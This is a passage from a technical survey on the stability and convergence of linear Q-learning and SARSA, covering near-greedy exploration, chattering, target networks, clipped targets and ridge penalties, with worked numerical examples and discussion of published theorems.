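Near-greedy data can also make the star stable. Suppose the solid action, which always leads to state 7, has the highest estimated value in every state. An ε-greedy agent with uniform exploration then takes it with probability 1 − ε/2. At γ = 0.99 the star is stable if state 7 receives more than about 86 per cent of the updates, so ε has to be below about 0.27. At γ = 0.95 the threshold is only 48 per cent, so ε = 0.5 is small enough.

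Meyn's simulations fit these numbers, although they used a version with 14 features and a reward of 10 in state 7. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, they were stable for ε = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, all hundreds of times larger than the theorem allows. Meyn also reports that ε-greedy training for detecting changes in a data stream worked only for extremely small ε.

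Liu and colleagues ran their own test with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and κ₀ = 100, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. This is weak evidence, because in their version every transition leads to state 7 whatever the action, so all the data from the second step on come from that state under any behaviour policy. With the features described earlier, learning would be stable under a fixed policy too.

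Liu and colleagues write that the tamed policy works because it preserves exploration, whereas ordinary policies become too greedy as the weights grow and then exploit errors. Meyn's proof supports a different explanation, in which greedy data provide the inward drift and exploration weakens it. The same inequality therefore holds for an ε-greedy policy without taming. Taming is needed because the rest of the proof relies on the smoothness it provides.

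### Bounded weights and the wrong policy

The one-state example also shows what can happen inside the bounded region. As ε tends to zero, the mean update under ε-greedy behaviour becomes

g(θ) = 2r₂ − 0.4θ for θ > 0

g(θ) = r₁ − 0.1θ for θ < 0

Both slopes are negative, so the weight stays bounded whatever the rewards r₁ and r₂ are. A positive solution exists only if r₂ is positive, and a negative one only if r₁ is negative.

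| r₁ | r₂ | The weight goes to | Resulting behaviour | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 from a positive start, −8 from a negative one | always action 2, or always action 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | always action 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | switches between the actions forever | 1 |

With the rewards in the top row, θ = 1 represents the true values exactly, and this solution is attracting under near-greedy data, though it was not under equal sampling. But near-greedy data also create a stable solution at θ = −8, where the estimates are −8 for action 1 and −16 for action 2. The estimate for action 1 is correct for an agent that always takes action 1. Taking action 2 once and action 1 from then on is worth −7, but the agent rarely takes action 2, so its data do little to correct the estimate of −16.

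Mehta and Meyn construct such a trap with two states, two actions, two weights and γ = 0.75. One feature is Q⋆ itself, so the weights (1, 0) represent it exactly. The other feature is the optimal Q-function for a different set of rewards, the rival rewards. These equal the true rewards for action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, which are the actions the optimal policy for the rival rewards takes. The table gives their example with costs converted to rewards.

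| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is 0 | Q⋆ | Rival feature | True value under the rival policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.33 | 0.216 | −4.94 | −6.56 | −6.56 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.03 | 0.608 | −2.92 | −8.57 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.34 | 0.844 | −4.41 | −5.41 | −6.92 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.24 | 0.313 | −1.92 | −3.68 | −3.68 |

(Mehta and Meyn print 3.5603 for the rival feature's cost at state 0 and action 0, but the Bellman equation gives 6.5603.)

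At the weights (0, 1), the greedy policy is the rival policy. The data then consist almost entirely of the two pairs on which the rewards agree. The estimates for those pairs are correct for the rival policy, so the average temporal-difference error is zero. The estimate for action 1 in state 0 is wrong, at −8.57. The action's true value is −5.10 even if the agent follows the rival policy afterwards, which is better than the −6.56 from action 0.

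Both solutions are stable because small changes in the weights near either one do not change the greedy policy. The data and the targets therefore follow nearly the same policy, and the algorithm behaves like on-policy TD learning. With ε = 0.001 and κ₀ = 20, the rival solution moves slightly, to (0.0076, 0.9942), while the correct solution stays at (1, 0) because the Bellman error there is zero at every state-action pair. Mehta and Meyn count only these two solutions, but a continuous mean update that points inwards far from the origin must also have an unstable solution between them.

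They ran the algorithm 500 times for 5,000 steps each, always starting from (0.5, 0.6). They chose this start so that the runs would divide roughly equally between the two limits, so we cannot infer from the split how often an agent would get trapped in general. Getting trapped more than doubles the discounted cost from state 0, from 2.92 under the optimal policy to 6.56 under the rival policy.

With a fixed random behaviour policy (ε = 1), Mehta and Meyn find that the correct weights are the only solution and that the mean path reaches them from every start. If the two actions are equally likely, solving the linear equations for each of the four greedy policies confirms that there is no other solution. Under this policy, the agent tries action 1 in state 0 often enough to correct its estimate. The result goes against the usual advice to let the behaviour follow the estimates, and Mehta and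 Meyn say that no theory explains why the fixed policy succeeds here. Since convergence to a good solution is not guaranteed, they suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the policy with the best estimated performance.

With a single weight, the algorithm under the tamed Gibbs policy provably converges almost surely to one of finitely many solutions, which may differ between runs. With two weights, the proof does not rule out a permanent cycle, and with more weights the behaviour could be more complicated.

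### Chattering between greedy policies

With the rewards 1 and −1 in the one-state example, no positive or negative weight is a solution. If the weight is positive, the agent takes action 2, and the reward of −1 pushes the weight down. If it is negative, the agent takes action 1, and the reward of 1 pushes it up. With decaying step sizes, the weight converges to zero, but the greedy action keeps changing. Gordon observed such behaviour in linear SARSA in the 1990s, and it became known as chattering.

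The balance at zero determines how the agent behaves on average. An update after action 1 moves the weight by +1 per unit of step size, and an update after action 2 moves it by −2. The updates cancel on average if the agent takes action 2 a third of the time. Its average reward is then 1/3 per step, although it could be 1.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, describe this limit with a differential inclusion. An ordinary differential equation cannot describe it, because the mean update jumps at zero and is never zero itself. Inside a region with one greedy policy, the weights follow the usual mean update. On a boundary between regions, they may follow any average of the neighbouring updates. If the updates on both sides point towards the boundary, the weights slide along it and stop where some average of the two is zero.

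Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the weights stay bounded and converge to a set that the inclusion allows, such as a solution inside a region or a stopping point on a boundary, but they don't give a convergence rate. The theorem covers Q-learning and SARSA under ε-greedy behaviour, with independent samples from the steady state of the current policy. It requires the matrix −A_π to be positive definite for every greedy policy π. This is always true for SARSA, and the calculation above shows that it is true for Q-learning if ε < 1 − γ².

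Their main example has two states, two actions and two weights, and the features represent Q⋆ exactly. They ran a variant of linear Q-learning that uses a target network and samples from stored past transitions. All three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to Q⋆, another converged to a suboptimal policy, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies. The inclusion has a stable point for each of these outcomes, and which one a run reaches is random. In another example, every run converges to the same weights, whose greedy policy is the worst of the four deterministic policies. The middle row of the one-state table is a smaller case of this, since the agent always ends up with the action worth 0.1 per step instead of the one worth 1.

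A smooth policy replaces the chattering with a fixed randomised policy. In the one-state example with rewards 1 and −1, κ₀ = 20 and negligible ε, the tamed Gibbs policy has a stable solution near θ = −0.03, where it takes action 2 about a third of the time. Meyn proves a related result for ε-greedy behaviour. If ε is below the limit in the boundedness theorem and the agent may break ties at random, the projected Bellman equation has a solution. In the example, this solution is θ = 0, with the tie broken in favour of one action a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time.

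### SARSA and smooth policies

SARSA replaces the maximum in the target with the estimate for the action a′ that the behaviour policy takes next:

θ ← θ + α φ(s,a) [ r + γ φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ]

The data and the target now follow the same policy, so the on-policy inequality applies at every θ, even when the behaviour is not near-greedy. For a close variant, Meyn proves that the weights stay bounded under the tamed Gibbs policy for any ε between 0 and 1 and any positive κ₀. But the policy still changes with the weights, so SARSA can chatter or have several solutions. In the one-state example, SARSA has the same mean update as Q-learning as ε tends to zero, so the same table describes both.

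Convergence to a single point requires the policy to respond only weakly to the weights. Suppose a change of ‖x‖ in the weights changes each action probability by at most C‖x‖. Let θ⋆ be a solution and x = θ − θ⋆. If the policy stayed as it is at θ⋆, the drift towards θ⋆ would be at least (1 − γ)ω‖x‖². The actual change in policy adds an error of at most CK‖x‖², where K depends on the rewards, the mixing time and the size of the weights. If

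CK < (1 − γ)ω

the drift still points towards θ⋆ from everywhere in the region where K is valid. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* uses a smoothness condition of this kind to study the convergence of linear SARSA. The finite-time analysis by Zou, Xu and Liang (2019) also requires a smooth policy and, as Liu and colleagues describe it, keeps the weights in a ball by projection, which bounds K. As with the earlier drift conditions, suitable 1/t steps then give a mean squared error of order 1/T after T updates, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues (2023) later analysed projected SARSA without aiming for a single point, and obtained a rate of convergence to a bounded region. The almost-sure and high-probability results of Liu and colleagues extend to SARSA without a projection, but again only to a bounded region.

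The smoothness condition is so strict that it keeps the policy nearly fixed. At γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.01, changing the weights by one unit may alter an action probability by at most 0.0001/K. The single solution may then rank the actions wrongly. In the one-state example with rewards −0.8 and 0.2, SARSA with an almost uniform policy has one solution, near θ = −0.42. This solution is stable but ranks the worse action first, even though the features can represent the optimal values exactly.

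## Target networks and truncation

The guarantees so far for unmodified linear Q-learning restrict the features, the discount factor or the behaviour policy. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri instead changed the algorithm by holding the targets fixed for a stretch of updates and clipping them. They prove an accuracy bound for any linearly independent features, any γ below 1 and any behaviour policy that keeps exploring. But the bound contains an error term that more data cannot reduce and that can exceed the values being estimated.

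Holding the targets fixed began as a practical device. The deep Q-network of 2015 computed its targets from a target network, an older copy of its weights that it refreshed from time to time. In their 2018 Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues compared four kinds of target. With the plain Q-learning target, 61 per cent of runs showed the soft divergence described earlier. Two of the other targets used double Q-learning, which picks the next action with one set of weights and evaluates it with the other, so an overestimate is less likely to enter the target. When the older copy picked the action and the current network evaluated it, the share fell to 33 per cent. The two targets that evaluated actions with the older copy were the most stable.

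### A regression inside a loop

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues runs for T rounds of K updates each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and feature vectors have length at most 1. During a round the target weights θ̂ stay fixed. The learning weights θ start at zero, and after each transition the agent makes the update

θ ← θ + α φ(s,a) [ r + γ max clip(φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ̂) − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ]

where clip moves any number outside the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ) to the nearer end of it. No true value lies outside this range. After K updates the agent copies θ into θ̂ and starts the next round from wherever the trajectory has reached.

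Within a round, the target for a given transition is a fixed number, so the update is stochastic gradient descent on an ordinary squared loss. The mean update is

ΦᵀD [ F(clip(Φθ̂)) − Φθ ]

and its matrix of derivatives is −ΦᵀDΦ. For two weight vectors that differ by x, the mean updates differ by −ΦᵀDΦx, whose inner product with x is −‖Φx‖²_D. This is at most −ω‖x‖², where ω is again the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ. Neither γ nor the transition matrix appears in this inequality, so off-policy data cannot reverse its sign. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), which combines a target network with ridge penalties, also describes the main update as least-squares regression.

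With enough small steps, each round ends near the exact fit to its targets. Without clipping, the rounds together amount to noisy projected value iteration. Chen and colleagues describe this as an online version of fitted Q-iteration, which refits the weights to a stored batch of transitions.

### Why holding the targets is not enough

A target network can only be as stable as the refitting it approximates. On Baird's star, refitting is ordinary value iteration, so holding the targets fixed prevents divergence. Chen and colleagues prove that a target network prevents divergence whenever there are as many linearly independent features as state-action pairs. Q-learning with a target network alone then reaches an expected error of ε with a number of samples that grows as ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors.

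On the two-state example with equal sampling and γ = 0.9, however, every exact fit multiplies the weight by 1.08. Shorter rounds fail too. Suppose each round makes m averaged updates and, as is usual with target networks, starts from the current weight instead of zero. Each update shrinks the distance to the refitted weight by a factor of 1 − 2.5α, so a round multiplies the weight by

1.08 − 0.08(1 − 2.5α)^m

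This exceeds 1 for every m and every α below 0.8, the limit for a stable regression. The target network still slows the growth greatly. At α = 0.1, the expected weight grows by a factor of about 4 × 10⁸ over 1,000 updates with plain Q-learning, but by a factor of only 2.2 with weights copied to the target network every 100 updates.

No long trajectory could supply the data for the two-state example. With a single action and data from a trajectory in its steady state, the on-policy inequality makes refitting a contraction. A counterexample with trajectory data therefore needs several actions. Chen and colleagues use one with two states and two actions, in which action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. The single feature equals the reward, which is 1 or 2 for the two actions in state 1 and 2 or 4 in state 2. The behaviour policy picks either action with equal probability. A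 refit then turns θ into

1 + 1.2γθ for θ ≥ 0, and 1 + 0.6γθ for θ < 0

At γ = 0.9 the slope for positive weights is again 1.08, and the weight grows without bound from every start.

For γ ≥ 5/6, the projected Bellman equation for this problem has no solution. This is an instance of Mehta and Meyn's third case. Meyn's objection to target networks therefore applies, because any limit reached with vanishing step sizes would have to solve that equation.

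### What clipping changes

Clipping replaces the equation with one that always has a solution:

Φθ = Π F(clip(Φθ))

The clipped targets are at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so every refitted weight vector has length at most 1/((1 − γ)√ω). Refitting therefore maps a ball continuously into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. If all the estimates at that point lie within the clipping limits, it also solves the equation without clipping. Otherwise it generally does not, and the fixed point depends on the clipping limit.

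The two-state example illustrates the mechanism, although it does not meet the sampling assumption of the theorem below. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10. Starting from θ = 1, the weight grows by 8 per cent per round until it passes 5, after 21 rounds. The estimate for state 2 then exceeds 10, so both targets are 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the least-squares fit gives θ = 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The weight stays there in every later round. The estimates are then 5.4 in state 1 and, after clipping, 10 in state 2, but both true values are zero. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there because this example has no noise, but any other start leads to 5.4 or −5.4.

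Chen and colleagues' own example has suitable data. With rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.9, the clipping limit is 40, and refitting converges to θ = 12.3.

| State | Action | Reward | True value | Clipped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 38.0 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Three of the four estimates are far too low, but action 2 has the higher estimate in both states, so the resulting policy always takes action 2, which is optimal. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the weight also settled at a positive value, which gives the same policy.

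Bounded estimates can still fail to converge. In Lee and Lim's case with features 1 and −10, where each refit multiplies the weight by about −4, clipping at 10 turns the growing oscillation into a permanent one between 4.02 and −4.02. (The data there again could not come from one long trajectory.)

Clipping has a practical advantage over forcing the weights into a ball, because the right size for the ball depends on the unknown solution, whereas the range of possible values follows from γ and the rewards. Clipping also takes little computation. Chen and colleagues show that clipping each entry of a Q-function separately gives a nearest point among all Q-functions within the limits, and an update needs only the entries for the next state.

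### The theorem and its four error terms

Write Q̂_t for the clipped estimates at the start of round t. The proof follows the error from one round to the next. If the refit were perfect, the new estimates would be F(Q̂_t), whose distance to Q⋆ in the maximum norm is at most γ times the old distance. The features cannot represent F(Q̂_t) exactly, which adds an approximation error. The regression also stops after K noisy updates, which adds at most the distance between its final weights and the exact fit, since feature vectors have length at most 1 and clipping never increases differences. Hence

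‖Q̂_{t+1} − Q⋆‖∞ ≤ γ‖Q̂_t − Q⋆‖∞ + approximation error + regression error

Clipping keeps both added errors bounded. Without it, the targets could grow from round to round, and the errors would grow with them.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. The behaviour policy has to give every action positive probability, and the resulting chain of states must be able to reach every state from every other without a fixed period. In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues require α ≤ ω(1 − γ)²/130 and K ≥ t_α + 1, where t_α is the mixing time. The expected error E‖Q̂_T − Q⋆‖∞ is then at most the sum of four terms:

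γ^T ‖Q̂_0 − Q⋆‖∞

2(1 − ωα)^((K − t_α − 1)/2) / ((1 − γ)²√ω)

24√(α(t_α + 1)) / ((1 − γ)²ω)

E_approx / (1 − γ)

The first term is the error that would remain after T rounds of exact value iteration. The second comes from starting each regression at zero and shrinks as rounds get longer. The third is the noise floor of the regression, which falls as the step size decreases.

The 2023 journal version defines the approximation term as

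E_approx = sup ‖clip(ΠF(Q)) − F(Q)‖∞ over all functions Q = clip(Φθ)

E_approx is the largest error, over all weight vectors and state-action pairs, that can result from clipping the estimates, applying the Bellman operator, refitting and clipping again. The 2022 definition considered only representable functions already within the limits, so it missed functions that clipping can produce but no weight vector represents.

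Chen and colleagues say that the result extends to behaviour policies that change between rounds, such as an ε-greedy policy based on the target weights, as long as the policies explore enough. Since the policy stays fixed within a round, the data distribution for the regression does too.

### Reading the bound with numbers

Take γ = 0.9, ω = 0.01 and a mixing time of 20. The largest step size the 2022 theorem allows is 0.01 × 0.01/130, or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. At that step size the noise term is

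24√(7.7 × 10⁻⁷ × 21) / (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 965

No true value in this problem exceeds 10, and clipping keeps every estimate within 10 of zero, so the bound gives no information. The journal version replaces the step-size condition with αt_α ≤ ω/130. This allows a step of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, at which the noise term is about 2,105.

The bound becomes informative if the steps are small enough. To bring the noise term down to 1, α must be about 8 × 10⁻¹³, even if the mixing time stays at 20. A round then needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ updates to bring the second term down to 1, and the first term needs 22 rounds to do the same. The bound therefore guarantees a combined error of 3 plus the approximation term after about 4 × 10¹⁶ updates, far more than the simulations needed to converge.

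The headline sample count of ε⁻²(1 − γ)⁻⁴ leaves out the eigenvalue ω. To bring the noise term below ε, α must be of order ε²ω²(1 − γ)⁴, and the regression then takes about 1/(ωα) updates. A round therefore needs of order

ε⁻² ω⁻³ (1 − γ)⁻⁴

updates, ignoring logarithms and the mixing time. The number of rounds adds another factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which the published count seems to omit. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, the m eigenvalues of ΦᵀDΦ add up to at most 1, and ω cannot exceed 1/m. With 100 features, ω = 0.01 is the best possible case and already contributes a factor of a million. Nearly redundant features or rarely visited states can make ω much smaller.

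Decaying steps α/(k + h) within each round remove the noise floor, but the rounds must get longer and longer. These steps require α > 1/ω, so the user again needs to know something about the eigenvalue.

### The approximation term as a worst case

The fourth term covers every function the algorithm could reach, including ones it never visits. In Chen and colleagues' example, the largest error occurs when the clipped estimates reach 40 in both states. The targets are then 37, 38, 38 and 40, the refit gives θ = 13.96, and the estimate for action 1 in state 1 falls short of its target by E_approx = 23.0. The fourth term is therefore 230, although no true value exceeds 40 and the actual error at the limit is 22.9.

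The fourth term can be large even when the features represent Q⋆ exactly. In the two-state example, where θ = 0 gives Q⋆ exactly, E_approx is 3.6 and the fourth term is 36. Because this term can be large, the theorem does not contradict the exponential lower bounds for realisable features. Chen and colleagues point out that their algorithm is not guaranteed to reduce the error below the fourth term, even when Q⋆ is representable.

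The term is zero in the tabular case, and the estimates approach Q⋆ as the rounds get longer and the steps smaller. The same holds in a linear Markov decision process, because the Bellman operator F maps every function to a representable one. Bellman completeness guarantees this only for functions that are already representable, and clipping can make a function unrepresentable. Completeness therefore makes the term zero under the 2022 definition but not always under the 2023 one. For example, suppose two states each lead back to themselves, and the feature and reward are both 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second. These features are complete, but θ = 20 gives estimates of 10 and 20, which are clipped to 10 and 10. With γ = 0.9 and equal sampling, the best linear fit to the Bellman update of the clipped estimates is off by 3.6 in the first state. Exact fits starting from zero would never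 reach θ = 20, so this error reflects how the bound measures error more than how the algorithm behaves.

### From value error to policy loss

An agent that learns Q̂ usually goes on to act greedily on it. Suppose every estimate is within ε of Q⋆, and let a be the action with the highest estimate in some state. The true value of a is at least its estimate minus ε. That estimate is at least the estimate for the best action, which in turn is at least the best action's true value minus ε. Choosing a instead of the best action therefore costs at most 2ε, and paying this cost at every step adds up to at most

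2ε / (1 − γ)

Chen and colleagues use this standard inequality to turn their bound into a bound on the expected loss of the greedy policy.

A one-state example shows that the factor can be tight. Two actions lead back to the same state with rewards 1 and 0.8, and γ = 0.9. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, the actions are worth 10 and 9.8. Errors of just over 0.1 in opposite directions can reverse the ranking. The agent then loses 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, which is nearly 20 times the error.

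With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the inequality is informative only if the value error is below ½. To keep the fourth term alone below ½, E_approx must be below 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.005 at γ = 0.99. These limits are very strict, but a large value error does not imply a large loss. In the four-row table above, one estimate is off by 22.9 and the policy is still optimal.

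### How often to copy the weights

Clipping ensures bounded estimates under every copying schedule, but it adds an error term. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, asks when a target network without clipping makes the weights converge to an exact solution of the projected equation. The answer again uses the joint spectral radius. Let C_π be the matrix by which an exact refit multiplies the error when the targets follow the policy π:

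C_π = (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ γΦᵀDPΠ^πΦ

If the agent copies the weights every m updates, a round of averaged updates multiplies the error by

C_π + (I − αΦᵀDΦ)^m (I − C_π)

or by a weighted average of such matrices, because of the maximum. At m = 1 this is the Q-learning matrix B_π. As m grows, the second part vanishes and leaves the refitting matrix, provided α is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ.

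Suppose the step size satisfies that condition and a solution exists. Lee proves that if the refitting matrices have a joint spectral radius below 1, the averaged algorithm converges from any start for every sufficiently long copying period, but the theorem does not give a minimum length. If the Q-learning matrices have a joint spectral radius below 1, the algorithm converges with copying after every update. Intermediate periods must be checked separately, since they can fail when both extremes converge or converge when both extremes fail.

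In small examples, the formula directly gives how long to hold the targets. For the policy-evaluation form of Baird's star at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the mean path converges if the agent holds its targets for about 77 updates or more and diverges for shorter periods. In Lee and Lim's case with features 1 and −10, longer periods cause divergence instead. At α = 0.1, copying after every update multiplies the weight by 0, copying after two updates multiplies it by −0.80, and copying after three multiplies it by −1.44. A target network copied every three updates therefore diverges on a problem that plain Q-learning solves.

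The step-size condition matters too. In their one-state case with feature 10, plain Q-learning with α = 0.1 also reaches the solution in one update. But holding the target fixed for two updates multiplies the weight by 9, because the regression is stable only for α below 0.02.

For a table whose entries all update at once, Lee finds that the radius per round of m updates is γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^m. Longer rounds reduce the error more per round but less per update. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, copying after every update gives a factor of 0.99 per update, while copying after every 22 updates gives 0.91 per round, or about 0.996 per update. If the algorithm is already stable, holding the targets fixed only slows its mean path.

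A soft target update moves the target weights a small way after every step instead of copying them occasionally:

θ̂ ← (1 − β)θ̂ + βθ

Lee proves that every sufficiently small positive β works if the refitting matrices have a radius below 1 and α satisfies the same limit as before. At β = 0 the target never moves, so the weights cannot learn beyond the first fit. Values of β near 1 work if the Q-learning matrices have a radius below 1, but only when the target moves after the learning weights. If the target moves first, it lags one update behind even at β = 1, and stability needs a separate check.

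These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the case with features 1 and −10, refitting diverges, but with α = 0.1 soft updates in the first order converge for every β in (0, 1]. A small β moves the target only slightly towards the refitted weight, so the overshoot that makes repeated refitting diverge does no harm. In the two-state example, soft updates fail for every β because the refitted weight has the same sign as the target weight and a larger magnitude.

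Lee's proofs cover the averaged algorithm. Lee leaves the noise to standard arguments, so the paper gives no finite-time bound for sampled updates. The result complements Chen and colleagues' theorem. Under Lee's conditions, the averaged weights converge to the projected solution, but that solution may still be far from Q⋆.

In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) conclude that a target network can offset poor conditioning in policy evaluation, where an update moves the weights much faster in some directions than in others. They prove convergence, even with off-policy data and nonlinear approximation, provided that regularity conditions hold and the copying frequency is well tuned. Baird's star fits this explanation because the regression corrects one part of the error 6.5 times as fast as another, and longer rounds between copies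 let the slow part catch up. The regularity conditions have to exclude the two-state example, where no copying frequency gives convergence.

### More weights than data points

Refitting is also easier to control when the model is over-parameterised, meaning it has enough weights to match any set of targets for the state-action pairs in the data. Che and colleagues showed in 2024 that target networks together with over-parameterised linear features can stabilise off-policy bootstrapping. Lee says their result mainly concerns value estimation and depends on further structural assumptions.

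If the data cover every state-action pair, repeated refitting is ordinary value iteration. This is the case on Baird's star, which is over-parameterised, with eight weights for seven states.

An exact fit is not enough to prevent divergence if the data omit some of the next states. Suppose all the data in the two-state example come from state 1. One weight can match one target exactly, so the model is over-parameterised for these data. The target is 0.9 times the estimate for state 2, which is always twice the estimate for state 1. Each exact fit therefore multiplies the weight by 1.8, and the target network diverges faster than under equal sampling. A guarantee for this case has to limit how much fitting the observed states changes the estimates at unseen next states.

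## Penalties, two-speed updates and gradient methods

A target network does not change the solutions of the projected Bellman equation, and clipping has an effect only when estimates fall outside the range of possible values. Other remedies change the equation or replace it with a loss to minimise. Several of them converge at any discount factor below 1, but often to the solution of a different problem.

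### Ridge penalties and their bias

A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero in proportion to their size:

θ ← θ + α ( φ(s,a) [ r + γ max φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ] − ηθ )

With a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, the mean update becomes g(θ) − ηθ, where η sets the penalty's strength. If the behaviour policy is fixed, a large enough η always stabilises the algorithm. By the switching identity, the mean updates at two weight vectors that differ by x now differ by (A_μ − ηI)x, so the penalty subtracts η‖x‖² from xᵀA_μx for every policy μ. The drift condition therefore holds once η exceeds the largest value of xᵀA_μx over all policies and all x of length 1. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson wrote in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that a direct penalty would not work for Q-learning because it was unclear how to choose η, but any η above this threshold works when the behaviour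 policy is fixed.

A smaller penalty may only slow the growth of the weights. On the policy-evaluation form of Baird's star, the weights grow at a rate of about 0.24 per unit of step size without a penalty, and 0.14 with η = 0.1.

The price is that the limit solves g(θ) = ηθ instead of g(θ) = 0. Take the diverging two-state example with equal sampling and γ = 0.9, and let the rewards be −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. The true values are then 1 and 2, which θ = 1 represents exactly. The penalised mean update is

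−0.2 + (0.2 − η)θ

and it is zero at θ = 0.2/(0.2 − η). The slope is negative, and the solution stable, only if η exceeds 0.2. But then the solution itself is negative.

| η | Solution | Estimates (true values 1 and 2) | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | leads away |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 and 4 | leads away |
| 0.21 | −20 | −20 and −40 | converges |
| 0.4 | −1 | −1 and −2 | converges |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 and −0.22 | converges |

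A weight of zero would be more accurate than any of the stable solutions. Penalties barely large enough to ensure stability produce the largest errors, because they leave a slope close to zero, and the constant −0.2 then puts the solution far from zero.

In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter (2022) observe that proper regularisation "fixes" the standard counterexamples, but they construct new ones in which it removes neither the instability nor the unbounded error. In the standard two-state and star examples, all rewards are zero, so the correct estimates are also zero and pulling the estimates towards zero adds no error.

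A penalty can also reduce error. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson tested one on Kolter's two-state evaluation problem, whose features fit the true values closely. Without a penalty, the solution's error grows without limit as the share of data from one state approaches about 0.71. The error still spiked at η = 0.01 but not at 0.02 or 0.03. Here the sampling makes the equation nearly singular and the penalty moves it away from the singularity, whereas in the two-state example above the penalty creates the singularity.

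### A smaller discount factor in disguise

Chen and colleagues object that a ridge penalty implicitly changes the discount factor. For a table with N equally sampled state-action pairs, the penalised solution satisfies

(1 + ηN) Q = F(Q)

This is the Bellman equation of a problem in which both the rewards and γ are divided by 1 + ηN. Scaling all the rewards does not change which actions are best, but a smaller γ can. With 1,000 pairs and η = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.09, and an agent would prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 5 two steps later. Under unequal sampling, a pair with frequency d has its reward and discount factor multiplied by d/(d + η), so both shrink most for rarely sampled pairs.

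Lim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Regularized Q-learning*, penalise the estimate instead of the weights, by subtracting ηφ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀθ in each update. For this version the objection holds exactly, whatever the features. The update direction is

φ(s,a) [ r + γ max φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − (1 + η)φ(s,a)ᵀθ ]

and taking out the factor 1 + η leaves the ordinary linear Q-learning update with reward r/(1 + η) and discount factor γ/(1 + η).

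Lim and colleagues prove convergence with probability one, without a rate, for independent samples and non-negative, orthogonal features. Their condition on η depends on how unevenly the data cover the pairs. Suppose a policy chose the next action after each sampled transition. Let ρ be the largest ratio, over all pairs and policies, of how often a pair would come next to how often it appears in the data. The condition is 1 + η > γ(1 + ρ)/2, so the effective discount factor must be below 2/(1 + ρ). With data from one long trajectory under a uniform behaviour policy, ρ is the number of actions, and the limit is 0.67 for two actions and 0.18 for ten. Under the drift condition for the unmodified algorithm, the limits are 0.71 and 0.32 in the same cases. The penalty therefore secures convergence by lowering the effective discount factor into a range where plain Q-learning already converges.

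This also explains the negative weights in the table above. With a single feature, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and η = 0.4 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.78. At that discount factor, the true values of the two states are about −0.11 and 0.89, and no multiple of the feature values 1 and 2 comes close to both. Features that can represent the optimal values of the original problem may fit the values of the penalized problem poorly.

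The error bound that Lim and colleagues give for the limit is

‖Φθ_η − Q⋆‖∞ ≤ [ ‖Q⋆ − ΠQ⋆‖∞ + ηR_max/(1 − γ) ] / (1 + η − γ‖Π‖∞)

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. Estimates of zero already have an error of at most R_max/(1 − γ). The bound can improve on that only if γ‖Π‖∞ is below 1, in which case repeated refitting converges without any penalty.

### Penalties combined with a target network

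Zhang, Yao and Whiteson add the ridge penalty to Q-learning with a slowly moving target network. They prove that the weights converge with probability one to a solution of the penalised equation, but give no rate. The result requires features that are small relative to the penalty. The behaviour policy may depend on the target weights and need not resemble the greedy policy, as long as it changes smoothly and keeps exploring. In the tests on Baird's star, a mild penalty without the target network did not prevent divergence.

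The periodic version by Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, does have a rate. Each round of updates with fixed targets approximately solves a ridge regression. The matrix Π_η = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ + ηI)⁻¹ΦᵀD takes the place of the projection, and it shrinks to zero as η grows. If γ‖Π_η‖∞ is below 1, successive rounds form a contraction. For independent samples, the expected squared maximum-norm distance to the penalised solution θ_η falls below ε after a number of samples of order

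(λ + η)‖θ_η‖² / ( ε (ω + η)³ (1 − γ‖Π_η‖∞)³ )

where λ and ω are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ΦᵀDΦ. No clipping is necessary, and the penalty softens the dependence on ω that made the bound for clipped targets so large. Yang and colleagues also extend the analysis to a single trajectory, with an extra factor for the time the chain takes to reach each pair.

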